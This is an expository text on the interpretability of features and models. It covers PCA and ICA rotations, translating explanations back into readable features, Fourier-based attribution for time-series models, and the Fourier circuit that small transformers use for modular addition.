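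ICA axes are also easier to find again in other data than PCA axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to word vectors for several languages, matched the resulting axes, and tried to translate English words by finding the nearest vector in the other language. On one collection of vectors, they translated 43% of the words correctly with ICA and 2% with PCA. This is good evidence that ICA finds stable axes, although they could still be hard to name.

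The benefit of rotation also depends on how one measures it. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) proposes a measure that uses all the words. For axis $k$, it takes every pair of words, multiplies their two scores on the axis, and multiplies the result by the similarity of their vectors $W_i$ and $W_j$. Adding this up over all axes gives

$$\sum_k \sum_{i,j} W_{ik}W_{jk}\,(W_i \cdot W_j) = \sum_{i,j}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

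Rotation does not change the similarity of any two vectors, so the total coherence of the axes is the same for every rotation. By this measure, a rotation can make one axis more coherent only by making others less coherent, and an uncentred SVD makes the first axis as coherent as possible. The intrusion tests give a different result because they use only the few words at the end of each axis.

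## Does an interpretable transformation make a model interpretable?

Suppose that every axis of a projection has a name that its users accept. A model then takes the scores and predicts something from them, such as a tooth's species. The whole calculation is

$$\hat y = f(T(x)),$$

where $T$ is the transformation and $f$ is the model. The transformation is interpretable to a person who can say what each of its outputs measures. The model is interpretable to a person who can follow how it gets from those outputs to a prediction. $T$ and $f$ are separate functions, and it is possible to understand one without understanding the other.

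Researchers disagree about how much the word "interpretable" should cover. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines it mainly by the form of the model. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. The paper uses a separate term, explainability, for connecting a model's parameters to knowledge of physics. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) also requires the features to have meanings that are already clear to the user. If a model works in transformed coordinates, people must be able to understand the transformation or trace it back to the original inputs. A linear regression on components that nobody can name therefore meets the first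 definition but not the second.

### Four combinations

| | People can follow the model | People can't follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| **People can say what the inputs mean** | Sparse regression on the trends of microbe populations | Deep network on a spectrogram |
| **People can't say what the inputs mean** | Linear regression on components of a network's activations | Deep network on word vectors |

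The microbe example comes from *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024). Sankaran simulated healthy and ill people with 144 species of microbe, each measured at 50 time points. The model was a sparse logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability and sets most of the weights to zero. One version received all 7,200 measurements for each person. Another received two summaries per species, the slope of a straight line through its 50 values and a measure of their curvature. With 500 people, the summaries raised accuracy on new cases from 78.0% to 87.8%. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, reached 86.4%. With 10,000 people, the transformer reached 87.7% and the regression on summaries reached 85.5%.

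The summaries also made the regression more stable. When Sankaran fitted each version to separate parts of the data, the fits on raw measurements shared only two selected inputs, while the fits on summaries shared 18. The slope is a weighted sum of 50 numbers, so it is a linear projection. It is easy to understand because its weights follow a simple rule, rising evenly from negative at the first time point to positive at the last.

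A spectrogram applies the Fourier transform to short, successive slices of a recording. Each of its numbers is the strength of one frequency in one slice. If a speech recogniser passes these numbers through a deep network with millions of weights, people can say exactly what each input means but can't follow what the network does with it.

PCA doesn't simplify such a network either. The first layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, $W$. If the inputs are the scores $V^\top x$, where the columns of $V$ are the loadings, then

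$$W(V^\top x) = (WV^\top)x.$$

A network with first-layer weights $WV^\top$ would make the same predictions directly from the original variables. Its later layers would be the same and just as hard to follow.

A linear probe on a network's activations can be hard to interpret even though its arithmetic is simple, because people may not know what an increase of one in unit 37 means. The same is true of a regression on the principal components of those activations.

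In the last combination, people can understand neither part. The 2016 paper *Why Should I Trust You?* calls the word vectors used in some text classifiers "incomprehensible" features. Its method, LIME, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier on similar texts, using only the presence or absence of each word. People can understand both parts of this explanation, but it describes the imitation, and the original classifier is no simpler.

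### Principal component regression

Principal component regression is a linear model fitted to PCA scores. Let $X$ be a table of centred data, let the columns of $V$ be the loadings of the components kept, and let $g$ be the regression coefficients on the scores. Measured from its average, the prediction is

$$\hat y = (XV)g = X(Vg) = Xb, \qquad b = Vg.$$

The coefficients $g$ belong to the components and the coefficients $b$ to the original variables. Both give exactly the same predictions.

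Take the standardised arm and leg lengths again, and suppose that an analyst uses them to predict body weight. The analyst keeps only PC1, which is $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, and finds a coefficient of 3 kilograms. In the original variables this becomes

$$b = 3 \times \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 \\ 0.71 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.12 \\ 2.12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The person with lengths $(1.5, 0.5)$ has a PC1 score of 1.41, so the model predicts a weight 4.24 kg above average. The second form splits this 4.24 kg into 3.18 kg from arm length and 1.06 kg from leg length.

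A reader learns from the component form that people with longer limbs overall tend to weigh more. Someone one standard deviation above average on PC1 has a score of 1.34 and a predicted weight about 4 kg above average. The other form is more convenient for someone who has measured a person's limbs. If one standard deviation of arm length is 4 cm, each extra centimetre of arm adds 0.53 kg to the prediction when leg length stays the same.

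However, the second form is easy to misread. The equal coefficients look like a discovery that arms and legs matter equally, but they are equal only because PC1 has equal loadings. Suppose that weight in fact depends only on arm length, with a coefficient of 4.24. Writing $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the two scores, arm length is $(t_1 + t_2)/\sqrt2$, so

$$y = 4.24\,x_1 = 3t_1 + 3t_2.$$

The scores are uncorrelated, so a regression on PC1 alone still gives a coefficient of 3, which maps back to coefficients of 2.12 each for arms and legs. This model accounts for 90% of the variation in weight even though its coefficient for legs should be zero. Adding PC2, also with a coefficient of 3, corrects the coefficients to 4.24 for arms and 0 for legs.

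An analyst may still have a good reason to leave PC2 out. If the noise in $y$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the sampling variance of each component's coefficient is

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\lambda_j}.$$

For the 101 people, the denominators are 180 for PC1 and 20 for PC2, so the coefficient for PC2 has nine times the variance of the coefficient for PC1. Dropping PC2 makes the estimates more stable but may bias them, because a component with little variance can still matter for prediction.

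With many variables, neither form is short. A model built on ten components of 400 variables has ten coefficients, but each component has 400 loadings. Mapping the coefficients back to the original variables removes the components from the formula and usually leaves 400 non-zero coefficients. This helps if the variables have familiar names, but if they are units in a neural network, the reader has an exact coefficient for each unit and no description of what the unit represents.

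### A simple model with confusing features

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that machine-learning models are "only as interpretable as their features". One of their main examples is a model that gives each report of possible child abuse a risk score from 1 to 20, to help social workers decide whether to investigate. The model is a lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. It takes more than 400 features from sources such as criminal records and earlier welfare referrals.

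In user studies, the team showed the social workers how much each feature had contributed to a score. Most of the confusion and distrust concerned the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. People had chosen all the features by hand and described them in ordinary language, but some descriptions were still awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Some features also seemed irrelevant. One expert could not imagine why missing birth dates for two parents would lower a child's risk.

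Better wording would fix the sibling feature but not the birth-date feature, because the expert already understood what the latter recorded and wanted to know why it should predict anything. Zytek and colleagues therefore distinguish several properties, including whether a feature is readable (people know what its name refers to) and whether it is meaningful (people have reason to believe that it relates to the outcome). PCA features usually aren't even readable unless someone explains which inputs they came from.

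The paper gives no count of the complaints in the child-welfare case, and the model there was linear, so the case can't show how much trouble a complicated model would have added. It does show that a simple model is not enough for these users, and the spectrogram example shows that clear features are not enough either. The slogan is most convincing as a claim that a model can be no clearer to its users than its features are.

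Zytek and colleagues propose separating two versions of the same data. The model-ready feature space is the format the model receives, which developers choose for accuracy. The interpretable feature space is the format most useful to the people making decisions. For example, one patch of land in a forest dataset is 3,179 metres above sea level. Its standardised elevation (0.784) and first PCA score (−1.965) suit a model, while its elevation zone ("subalpine") suits a forester.

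They propose undoing the model-ready transformations before showing anyone an explanation. This means converting standardised values back to metres or dollars, and square roots back to the original quantities. Many models need a separate yes-or-no column for each category, and the explanation should merge these into a single feature. But a developer debugging the model may prefer to see the data exactly as the model receives them. *xMICD*, a 2026 paper on medical diagnosis codes, builds on the same argument and tries to create features that suit both the model and clinicians.

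### Translating an explanation back

Doing this by hand takes a lot of code, so Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, present software that automates it. Pyreal uses four feature spaces. For a block of houses in California, they might look like this:

| Feature space | Location of the block |
|---|---|
| Original | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | "Neighbourhood is Oceanview" = true |
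| Algorithm-ready, for the method that generates explanations | Neighbourhood = Oceanview |
| Interpretable | Neighbourhood = Oceanview (San Francisco) |

The explanation needs its own translation rules. Suppose it lists how much each feature raised or lowered a predicted house price. If the model used one yes-or-no column per neighbourhood, Pyreal adds up those columns' contributions into one contribution for neighbourhood. If the model used standardised values, the contributions stay the same and only the values displayed beside them change. Some transformations have no reverse rule. Zytek and colleagues give the example of several features combined into one, whose contribution may be impossible to divide among the originals.

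A principal component is a combined feature of this kind, but in a linear model the division is straightforward. The PC1 contribution of 4.24 kg in the limb example is exactly 3.18 kg for the arms plus 1.06 kg for the legs. This stops working as soon as the model is non-linear. If it predicts the square of the PC1 score, then

$$t_1^2 = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2 + x_1x_2.$$

For the same person, the total is 2, of which 1.125 comes from the arms alone, 0.125 from the legs alone and 0.75 from the product of the two. An explanation method can use some rule to split that 0.75 between the arms and the legs, but the formula gives no reason to prefer one split over another.

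Zytek and colleagues tested whether translated explanations help by recruiting 94 people, 30 of whom had worked in real estate. Each participant saw explanations in the interpretable format for one dataset and in the model-ready format for another, and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. Among people without real-estate experience, those with little data experience rated the interpretable format higher on average (3.06 versus 2.40), while those with more data experience rated the model-ready format higher (3.01 versus 2.73). The real-estate workers rated the housing explanations 2.88 in the interpretable format and 2.72 in the model-ready format.

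These are ratings of usefulness, and people can find an explanation useful without understanding the model. The written comments are more informative. One participant asked "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Participants with little data experience questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments on the interpretable versions (for example, objecting that income had too large an effect) but in only one on the model-ready versions. Clearer features apparently let some people criticise the model. The study tested standardised values and recoded categories, not principal components, so it supports translating PCA scores only by analogy.

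Translation can also hide things. Zytek et al. (2022) describe how a developer could put race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", so the explanation no longer shows the effect of race itself. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, warn that explanation methods often use a default set of readable features, which can introduce unstated assumptions. A reader who sees only the translated version cannot notice either problem.

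### Explaining a model along new directions

Pyreal goes from the model's features back to more familiar ones. An analyst can also do the reverse, leaving the model as it is and explaining it in terms of principal components that it never received. This requires a transformation with an inverse, such as PCA with all components kept. If $w = T(x)$ are the new coordinates and $\hat f$ is the trained model, the analyst studies

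$$\hat g(w) = \hat f(T^{-1}(w)).$$

To see how PC1 affects a model's predictions, the analyst gives every row of the data the same PC1 score and leaves the other scores unchanged. The inverse transformation turns these scores back into ordinary features, which the model can process. The average prediction is one point on a partial-dependence plot, and repeating the process with other PC1 scores gives the rest of the curve. The software package wiml wraps a trained model in this inverse transformation so that standard explanation tools can work with it.

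One case study concerns rock glaciers in the Andes of central Chile. These slow-moving masses of frozen ground show no ice on the surface, so they are hard to spot in satellite images. The data cover 1,000 locations, half of which have the flow structures typical of rock glaciers. Each location has 46 features, six describing the terrain and 40 describing the texture of the image. The texture features come from filters that respond to stripes of different widths, and most are nearly copies of one another. A typical feature has a correlation of 0.92 with its closest match. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is right 80.8% of the time.

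Plotting the features one at a time gives 46 curves with no clear overall pattern. The analysis therefore applies PCA to the texture features alone, because they correlate only weakly with the terrain. The first two components explain 72.2% of the texture variance. PC1 is roughly an average of all 40 texture features and measures how striped the ground looks. High PC2 scores indicate patterns without distinct, repeated stripes. The forest's predicted probability of a rock glacier generally rises with PC1, except at very high scores, which also occur along eroded channels. High PC2 scores usually lower the predicted probability. Individual texture features look unimportant in the forest, but these two components rank very high in importance.

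A new forest trained on the components could be plotted this way directly, but its accuracy was 78.9%, lower than the original forest's. Explaining the original forest avoids that loss. The component names are expert interpretations of the loadings, and the study did not test whether other people would understand them.

In the limb example, a plot of a model's predictions along PC1 can hide which limbs the model uses. If a model multiplies arm length by 4.24 and doesn't use leg length, its prediction rises by 3 kg per unit along PC1, so the plot shows a clear effect of "overall limb length". The plot is correct, because moving along PC1 lengthens the arms and legs together, but it doesn't show that leg length has no effect on the prediction. Similarly, moving along the first texture component changes all 40 features at once, so a plot along it can't show which ones the forest uses. The first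 two components also leave out 27.8% of the texture variance, which the forest can also use.

Whether this matters depends on the question. A geologist who wants to know whether the forest responds to stripes on the ground gets a better answer from the component than from 40 tiny individual effects. An engineer who suspects one filter is faulty needs the individual features.

The altered rows may also be unlike any real location. The case study also explains the forest along a wetness index, which is calculated from the slope and the area that drains into a location and was not one of the forest's inputs. Reconstructing slopes for the partial-dependence plot roughly doubled their range compared with the real data. A related plot that uses only small, local changes widened the range by about a quarter. Where a curve depends on slopes outside the real range, it describes how the forest behaves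 on land that the data do not contain.

### Why linear models count as interpretable

PCA regression and LIME rely on the idea that people can understand linear models. In the philosophical study *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) gives four reasons for this idea.

- A linear model has a simple shape. With one input it is a line, with two it is a flat plane, and with more it is the equivalent of a plane in a higher dimension.
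- Each coefficient has a plain meaning, the strength with which its input affects the output.
- The contributions simply add up, so the effect of one input never depends on another.
- The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who understands the model at one point understands all of it.

A linear model keeps all four properties when its inputs are replaced with principal components, because $Xb$ and $(XV)g$ are both linear. This is true even if nobody can say what the components mean. Räz's account therefore explains why people can follow a linear model, but it doesn't require them to know what the inputs measure.

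Other simple models are more sensitive to the choice of axes. Räz argues that people understand a decision tree in a different way, by seeing how its yes-or-no questions divide the data into regions. Suppose that a tree asks whether standardised arm length is above 1. In the coordinates of the principal components, the question becomes

$$t_1 + t_2 > 1.41,$$

which involves both scores. A tree that may ask about only one score at a time needs many questions to approximate this diagonal boundary. Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, have a similar problem. The single curve $x_1^2$ becomes $\tfrac12t_1^2 + \tfrac12t_2^2 + t_1t_2$, where the last term mixes the two scores. Of course, a boundary that is diagonal in the original variables may become a single question about a component, so PCA can also make a tree simpler.

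Räz concludes that interpretability depends on the number of inputs, the size of the model, the shape of its curves and the complexity of its interactions. Reducing the number of dimensions addresses only the first of these, so it does not necessarily make a model more interpretable. PCA, for example, can reduce the number of inputs while making their interactions more complex.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argues that linear models are less transparent than they look. People can't grasp a model as a whole when it has many inputs, and linear models often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of more complex models. Räz agrees about many inputs but thinks the problem affects all models. He sets aside the point about processed features because it concerns understanding the world with a model, not understanding the model itself. That distinction is reasonable for a philosopher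 or a developer, but it doesn't help the social workers much, because they wanted to understand a child's situation and couldn't do so without knowing what the features meant.

### Moving the difficulty somewhere else

An explanation in new coordinates may be short only because the hard part of the calculation has moved into the transformation that produces them. In an extreme case, one could define a single new coordinate as the model's own prediction. A model that uses this coordinate just copies its input to its output, which doesn't explain how the prediction was computed. Since every model can be rewritten this way, a simple final step is no evidence that people understand the whole calculation.

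*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a less extreme version. It replaces raw inputs such as pixels with a small number of concepts, and the reader interprets the model as linear in those concepts near a given input. The concepts may be sums over parts of the input, expert-designed filters, similarities to chosen examples, or features that a network learns under certain constraints. A reader can check a sum or a comparison with an example. If a deep network computes the concepts, the reader can follow how the model combines them but has to trust that each one measures what its name suggests.

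Moving the difficulty can still be worthwhile when people can use the names of the components without looking up the loadings, and when they can use the same names for many models. Anyone who knows what "size" means for the fossil teeth can apply it to a model that predicts species and to another that predicts diet. Listing all the loadings is worse than listing 400 coefficients, because ten components of 400 variables have 4,000 loadings. Sankaran similarly argues that people can interpret hidden variables in general only if they can relate them to something they already know.

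The name also has to give people the right expectations about the model. "Overall limb length" is a good name for PC1, but it suggests that longer legs alone will raise the predicted weight. They do in the regression on PC1 but not in the model that ignores the legs, even though both models have the same slope along PC1.

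## When does a Fourier transform make data or a network easier to understand?

Each Fourier axis has an exact label, its number of cycles. These labels are useful when a signal repeats or when an operation treats every position in the signal the same way. They are much less useful for a single event at a single moment.

### Convolution becomes multiplication

Suppose a weather station smooths its record by averaging each reading with the one before it. The rule is the same at noon and at midnight, so if all the readings move six hours later, the smoothed readings move six hours later too. An operation with this property is shift-invariant. Every linear shift-invariant operation is a convolution, which slides one set of weights $w$ along the signal:

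$$y_n = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} w_m\,x_{n-m}$$

The record wraps around here, so the reading before the first one is the last one. If the input is a single wave, the output is

$$\sum_{m} w_m\,e^{2\pi ik(n-m)/N} = \Big(\sum_{m} w_m\,e^{-2\pi ikm/N}\Big)\,e^{2\pi ikn/N} = W_k\,e^{2\pi ikn/N}.$$

This is the same wave multiplied by one number, $W_k$, the Fourier coefficient of the weights. The waves are therefore eigenvectors of every convolution. (PCA returns waves for some data for the same reason, even if nothing in the data oscillates.) Any signal is a sum of waves, so

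$$Y_k = W_kX_k.$$

The four temperatures 3, 1, −1 and 1 have the Fourier coefficients 4, 4, 0 and 4. Averaging each temperature with the one before it uses the weights ½, ½, 0 and 0, whose coefficients are $1$, $(1-i)/2$, $0$ and $(1+i)/2$. Multiplying the two lists of coefficients gives $4$, $2-2i$, $0$ and $2+2i$, the coefficients of the smoothed record 2, 2, 0, 0. The first multiplier is 1, so the average stays at one degree. The multiplier for the daily wave has size 0.71 and phase −45°, so the wave's amplitude shrinks from 2 degrees to 1.41 and its peak comes three hours later.

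In the original coordinates, each smoothed reading combines two readings. In the Fourier basis, each output coefficient depends on only one input coefficient, so $N$ multipliers describe the whole operation.

Neural networks often use convolutions, but alternate them with non-linear steps that mix the frequencies. A common non-linear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the pure wave 1, 0, −1, 0 into the spike 1, 0, 0, 0, which changes its Fourier coefficients from 0, 2, 0, 2 to 1, 1, 1, 1. The Fourier basis therefore simplifies each convolution but not necessarily the whole network.

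### Spikes and missing phases

A spike spreads evenly over all frequencies wherever it occurs. There is a general limit on how compact a description can be in both bases at once:

$$(\text{non-zero readings}) \times (\text{non-zero coefficients}) \ge N$$

In a series of four readings, a single spike has one nonzero value in time and four in frequency, while a constant nonzero temperature has four in time and one in frequency. The product of the two counts is four in both cases, and a form of the uncertainty principle says it can't be lower for any nonzero signal of this length. A Fourier transform therefore makes a steady hum easier to describe, but it doesn't help with a single irregular heartbeat, which is easier to describe by when it happens.

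A power spectrum keeps only the squared sizes of the coefficients, so it can hide more than a shift in time. The readings 4, 0, 0, 0 and −2, 2, 2, 2 both have a power of 16 at every frequency, because their coefficients differ only in phase. If the readings are temperatures and the first is taken at noon, one day is at zero degrees except for a warmer noon, and the other is at two degrees except for a frost at noon.

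### Attributing a prediction to frequencies

Many models take a recording as a list of samples, but an analyst can still explain their predictions by frequency. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a virtual inspection layer, which puts a Fourier transform followed by its inverse in front of the model, much as the study of rock glaciers did with PCA. The predictions stay the same, but an explanation method can treat the Fourier coefficients as the inputs.

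Vielhaben and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. Each sample $x_n$ ends up with a share $R_n$ of the prediction. To pass these shares on to frequencies, write every sample as a sum of waves, with $x_n^{(k)}$ for the part due to frequency $k$. Then

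$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{x_n^{(k)}}{x_n}\,R_n.$$

The shares of all frequencies add up to the same total as the shares of all samples.

Suppose a model predicts the noon temperature minus the midnight temperature. For the record 3, 1, −1, 1, starting at noon, the prediction is 4, with 3 coming from noon and 1 from midnight. The record is also the sum of a constant, 1, 1, 1, 1, and a daily wave, 2, 0, −2, 0. The constant adds 1 at noon and subtracts 1 at midnight, so it contributes 0, and the wave contributes 2 + 2 = 4. Splitting the prediction by frequency makes it obvious that the model measures the daily swing.

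Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on artificial signals for which they knew the right explanation. A small network almost always correctly detected which of four frequencies were present. The method placed 94% of the positive relevance on the right frequencies when there was little noise, and 80% when there was a lot. A simpler method that uses only the network's gradient placed 51% and 46% there. When plotted over time, the relevance was spread almost uniformly, so a reader could not have guessed the task from the plot.

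They also planted a shortcut in a network that recognises spoken digits, by adding noise to every "zero" in the training data. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In the frequency explanation, the relevance was between 0 and 50 Hz, the same range as the noise. The explanation over time hinted only weakly at the shortcut, with some relevance at the start and end of the recording, when nobody was speaking.

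For a heartbeat classifier, the most relevant frequency was $k = 0$, the mean of the signal, in 44.3% of the test samples. Cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the beat, so Vielhaben and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned a shortcut. Changing the input confirmed the shortcut for the digits, but the conclusion about heartbeats is based on the relevance scores. Adding a constant to the recordings would be a simple way to test it.

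### Choosing between time and frequency

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, apply the same idea to integrated gradients, a method that moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as silence, to the real recording and adds up the effect of each coordinate. They prove a direct link to the mechanism for a very small network, with one convolution, a ReLU and an average. If the input is a wave of amplitude $a$ and the convolution multiplies that frequency by a factor of size $b$, the attribution to that frequency is

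$$\frac{ab}{\pi},$$

and every other frequency gets zero. The explanation therefore shows which frequencies the filter lets through. Larger networks have no such formula, so Kechris and colleagues tested a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor by deleting parts of its input. Deleting the 3% of Fourier coefficients with the highest attributions changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average. Deleting the top 3% of time samples changed it by 10.

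This confirms that the model depends on those frequencies, but deleting them is more severe than deleting samples. Most of a regular pulse's strength is in a few coefficients, so deleting those removes the pulse from the entire recording, while deleting 3% of the samples leaves most beats in place. In one recording where the model's estimate was off by 27 beats per minute, the attributions highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, which helps someone decide whether to trust the estimate.

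Whether time samples or frequencies give the more faithful explanation can depend on the attribution method. Vielhaben and colleagues started from silence, added the most relevant features first, and measured how quickly the digit network recovered the right answer. With relevance propagation, time samples scored 0.73 and frequencies 0.66 (higher is better). With integrated gradients, time samples scored 0.34 and frequencies 0.60. They warn that such partly filled recordings contain artefacts, which may affect the two bases differently.

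Some models use both features concentrated in time and features concentrated in frequency. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) describes models that forecast pedestrian numbers and hourly weather. The time explanation highlighted the last time step, and the frequency explanation highlighted one frequency. By the uncertainty principle, a single feature cannot be this concentrated in both time and frequency, so the explanations show different features and a user needs both.

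Kechris and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen transform produces maps that look clean but mislead. A map over frequencies usually has a few tall peaks, even when the model responds to something else that happens to affect those frequencies. Each map explains only one prediction, though *CENDRe* (2026) extends the inspection layer to patterns that a network uses across many inputs.

### Do people understand these explanations?

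*Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) introduced AudioMNIST, a dataset of 30,000 spoken-digit recordings used in many of these studies. The researchers trained one network to recognise the speaker's gender from spectrograms, and it reached 96% accuracy. The relevance maps highlighted low frequencies, so they guessed that the network used the pitch of the voice and its multiples.

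To test this, the researchers stretched or compressed the frequency axis until male recordings had roughly the pitch of female ones, and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20%, so the network predicted the wrong gender about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood what the network used, because they could predict how to fool it. The maps for digit classification also showed distinct patterns, but the researchers found them hard to connect to speech sounds. Both tasks used the same axes, but only the explanation for gender was easy to put into words.

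In a later version of the work, Becker and colleagues turned relevance maps into sound, and participants in a user study found these audible explanations easier to interpret than visual ones. This is weak evidence for the Fourier basis, because the study compared sound with visuals rather than frequencies with time samples. Vielhaben and colleagues mention another comparison, in which users preferred similar examples from the training data to any time series with relevance scores drawn on top.

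According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), most explanation methods for audio still concern the input and don't describe what the hidden units encode. Researchers have to apply the Fourier transform to the network itself to learn that.

### Adding on a clock face

The classic case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The Fourier basis suits this operation because adding 5 moves the hour hand by the same amount wherever it starts.

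Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. On a clock with 12 numbers, the algorithm has three steps.

First, each number becomes an angle, at 30° per hour, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.

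Next, the network adds the angles. It has no angles to add directly, only cosines and sines, so it uses two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = (-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$$

The result is the point at 60°. This is correct, since 270° + 150° = 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more.

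Finally, the network scores each possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the difference between 60° and the angle of $c$. The score is 1 for $c = 2$, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock.

The right answer wins, but only by 0.13. Adding a second frequency makes the result clearer. If the hand moves 150° per hour instead of 30°, then 9 becomes 270°, 5 becomes 30°, and the sum is 300°, which is again the angle for 2. The numbers 1 and 3 are now far from 2 and score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. In general, with $P$ numbers on the clock and frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/P$, the score for $c$ is a weighted sum of terms

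$$\cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which all peak together only at the right answer.

### Evidence for the circuit

Nanda and colleagues studied a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Its single layer has four attention heads, which move information between the two numbers, followed by 512 ordinary units. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The Fourier structure is easy to see. The table that turns each number into an activation noticeably uses six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network relies on five of them, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the 512 units to the answers lie almost entirely along ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the units' activations onto these directions, $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$ explained 93–98%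 of the variance in the resulting numbers.

The axes of a low-dimensional projection of the activations can therefore be labeled exactly, even though the individual units had no labels. Most of the units are also simple in the Fourier basis. For 433 of the 512, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. People needed the Fourier transform to see what each neuron was computing, so the neuron basis was not the main obstacle here.

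Periodic activations could still be a side effect, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network and measured its loss, which is high when the network assigns the right answer a low probability.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the activations | 5.27 |
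| Remove all frequencies except the five from the output | 0.00000007 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss, but removing any other frequency did not. On its own, this is weak evidence about the network's inner workings, because deleting a large part of the output is bound to damage it. Replacing the units with formulas is more informative, because the rest of the network still works when it receives the values the theory predicts.

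The Fourier description also helped explain how the network learns. The network soon gets nearly all the training sums right, but does badly on new ones until about 10,000 rounds of training, when its accuracy on these suddenly jumps. This delayed jump is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies at earlier stages of training and found that the circuit forms gradually between about rounds 1,400 and 9,400, well before accuracy on new sums improves. The jump comes while the network is losing its memorised answers.

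### Other algorithms and other bases

Finding a circle in a network doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Ziqian Zhong and others showed in 2023 that different training settings can lead networks to learn different algorithms for the same task. They called the algorithm described above the clock and the alternative the pizza. The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the points on the circle for the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210° from the centre, and so does the midpoint between 8 and 6. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have midpoints on this line, so the network can read the answer from the line without first computing the cosine and sine of the sum.

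The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre. The network needs other frequencies to handle these pairs. A plot of the stored numbers shows the same circle for both algorithms, so telling them apart requires following the later steps of the computation.

Networks also differ in the number of frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work found every available frequency in simple one-layer networks without attention and far fewer in one-layer transformers, but it argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn algorithms that don't rely on the trigonometric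 identities. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that the identities also fit an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

The ordinary Fourier basis is also specific to addition, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out in a study of other mathematical operations. Multiplication shows what can go wrong. Networks that multiply modulo a prime appear to use all frequencies, and this suggested that their algorithm was messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the choice of basis. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are

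$$3^0 = 1,\quad 3^1 = 3,\quad 3^2 = 2,\quad 3^3 = 6,\quad 3^4 = 4,\quad 3^5 = 5.$$

Modulo 7, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5 = 5$, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If the numbers go around the circle in order of their exponents instead of their size, multiplication becomes a rotation. In the Fourier basis for that order, the network's stored numbers are sparse and its neurons fall into clear groups by frequency. A crowded spectrum can therefore result from choosing the wrong transform, even when the network uses a simple algorithm.

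### Fourier spikes in language models

Large language models learn numbers from ordinary text, and their number representations also show Fourier structure. A model such as Llama 3 stores a separate vector for each whole number from 0 to 999. A Fourier transform of these vectors, taken in number order, shows clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 component separates odd numbers from even ones, and the period-10 component follows the last digit.

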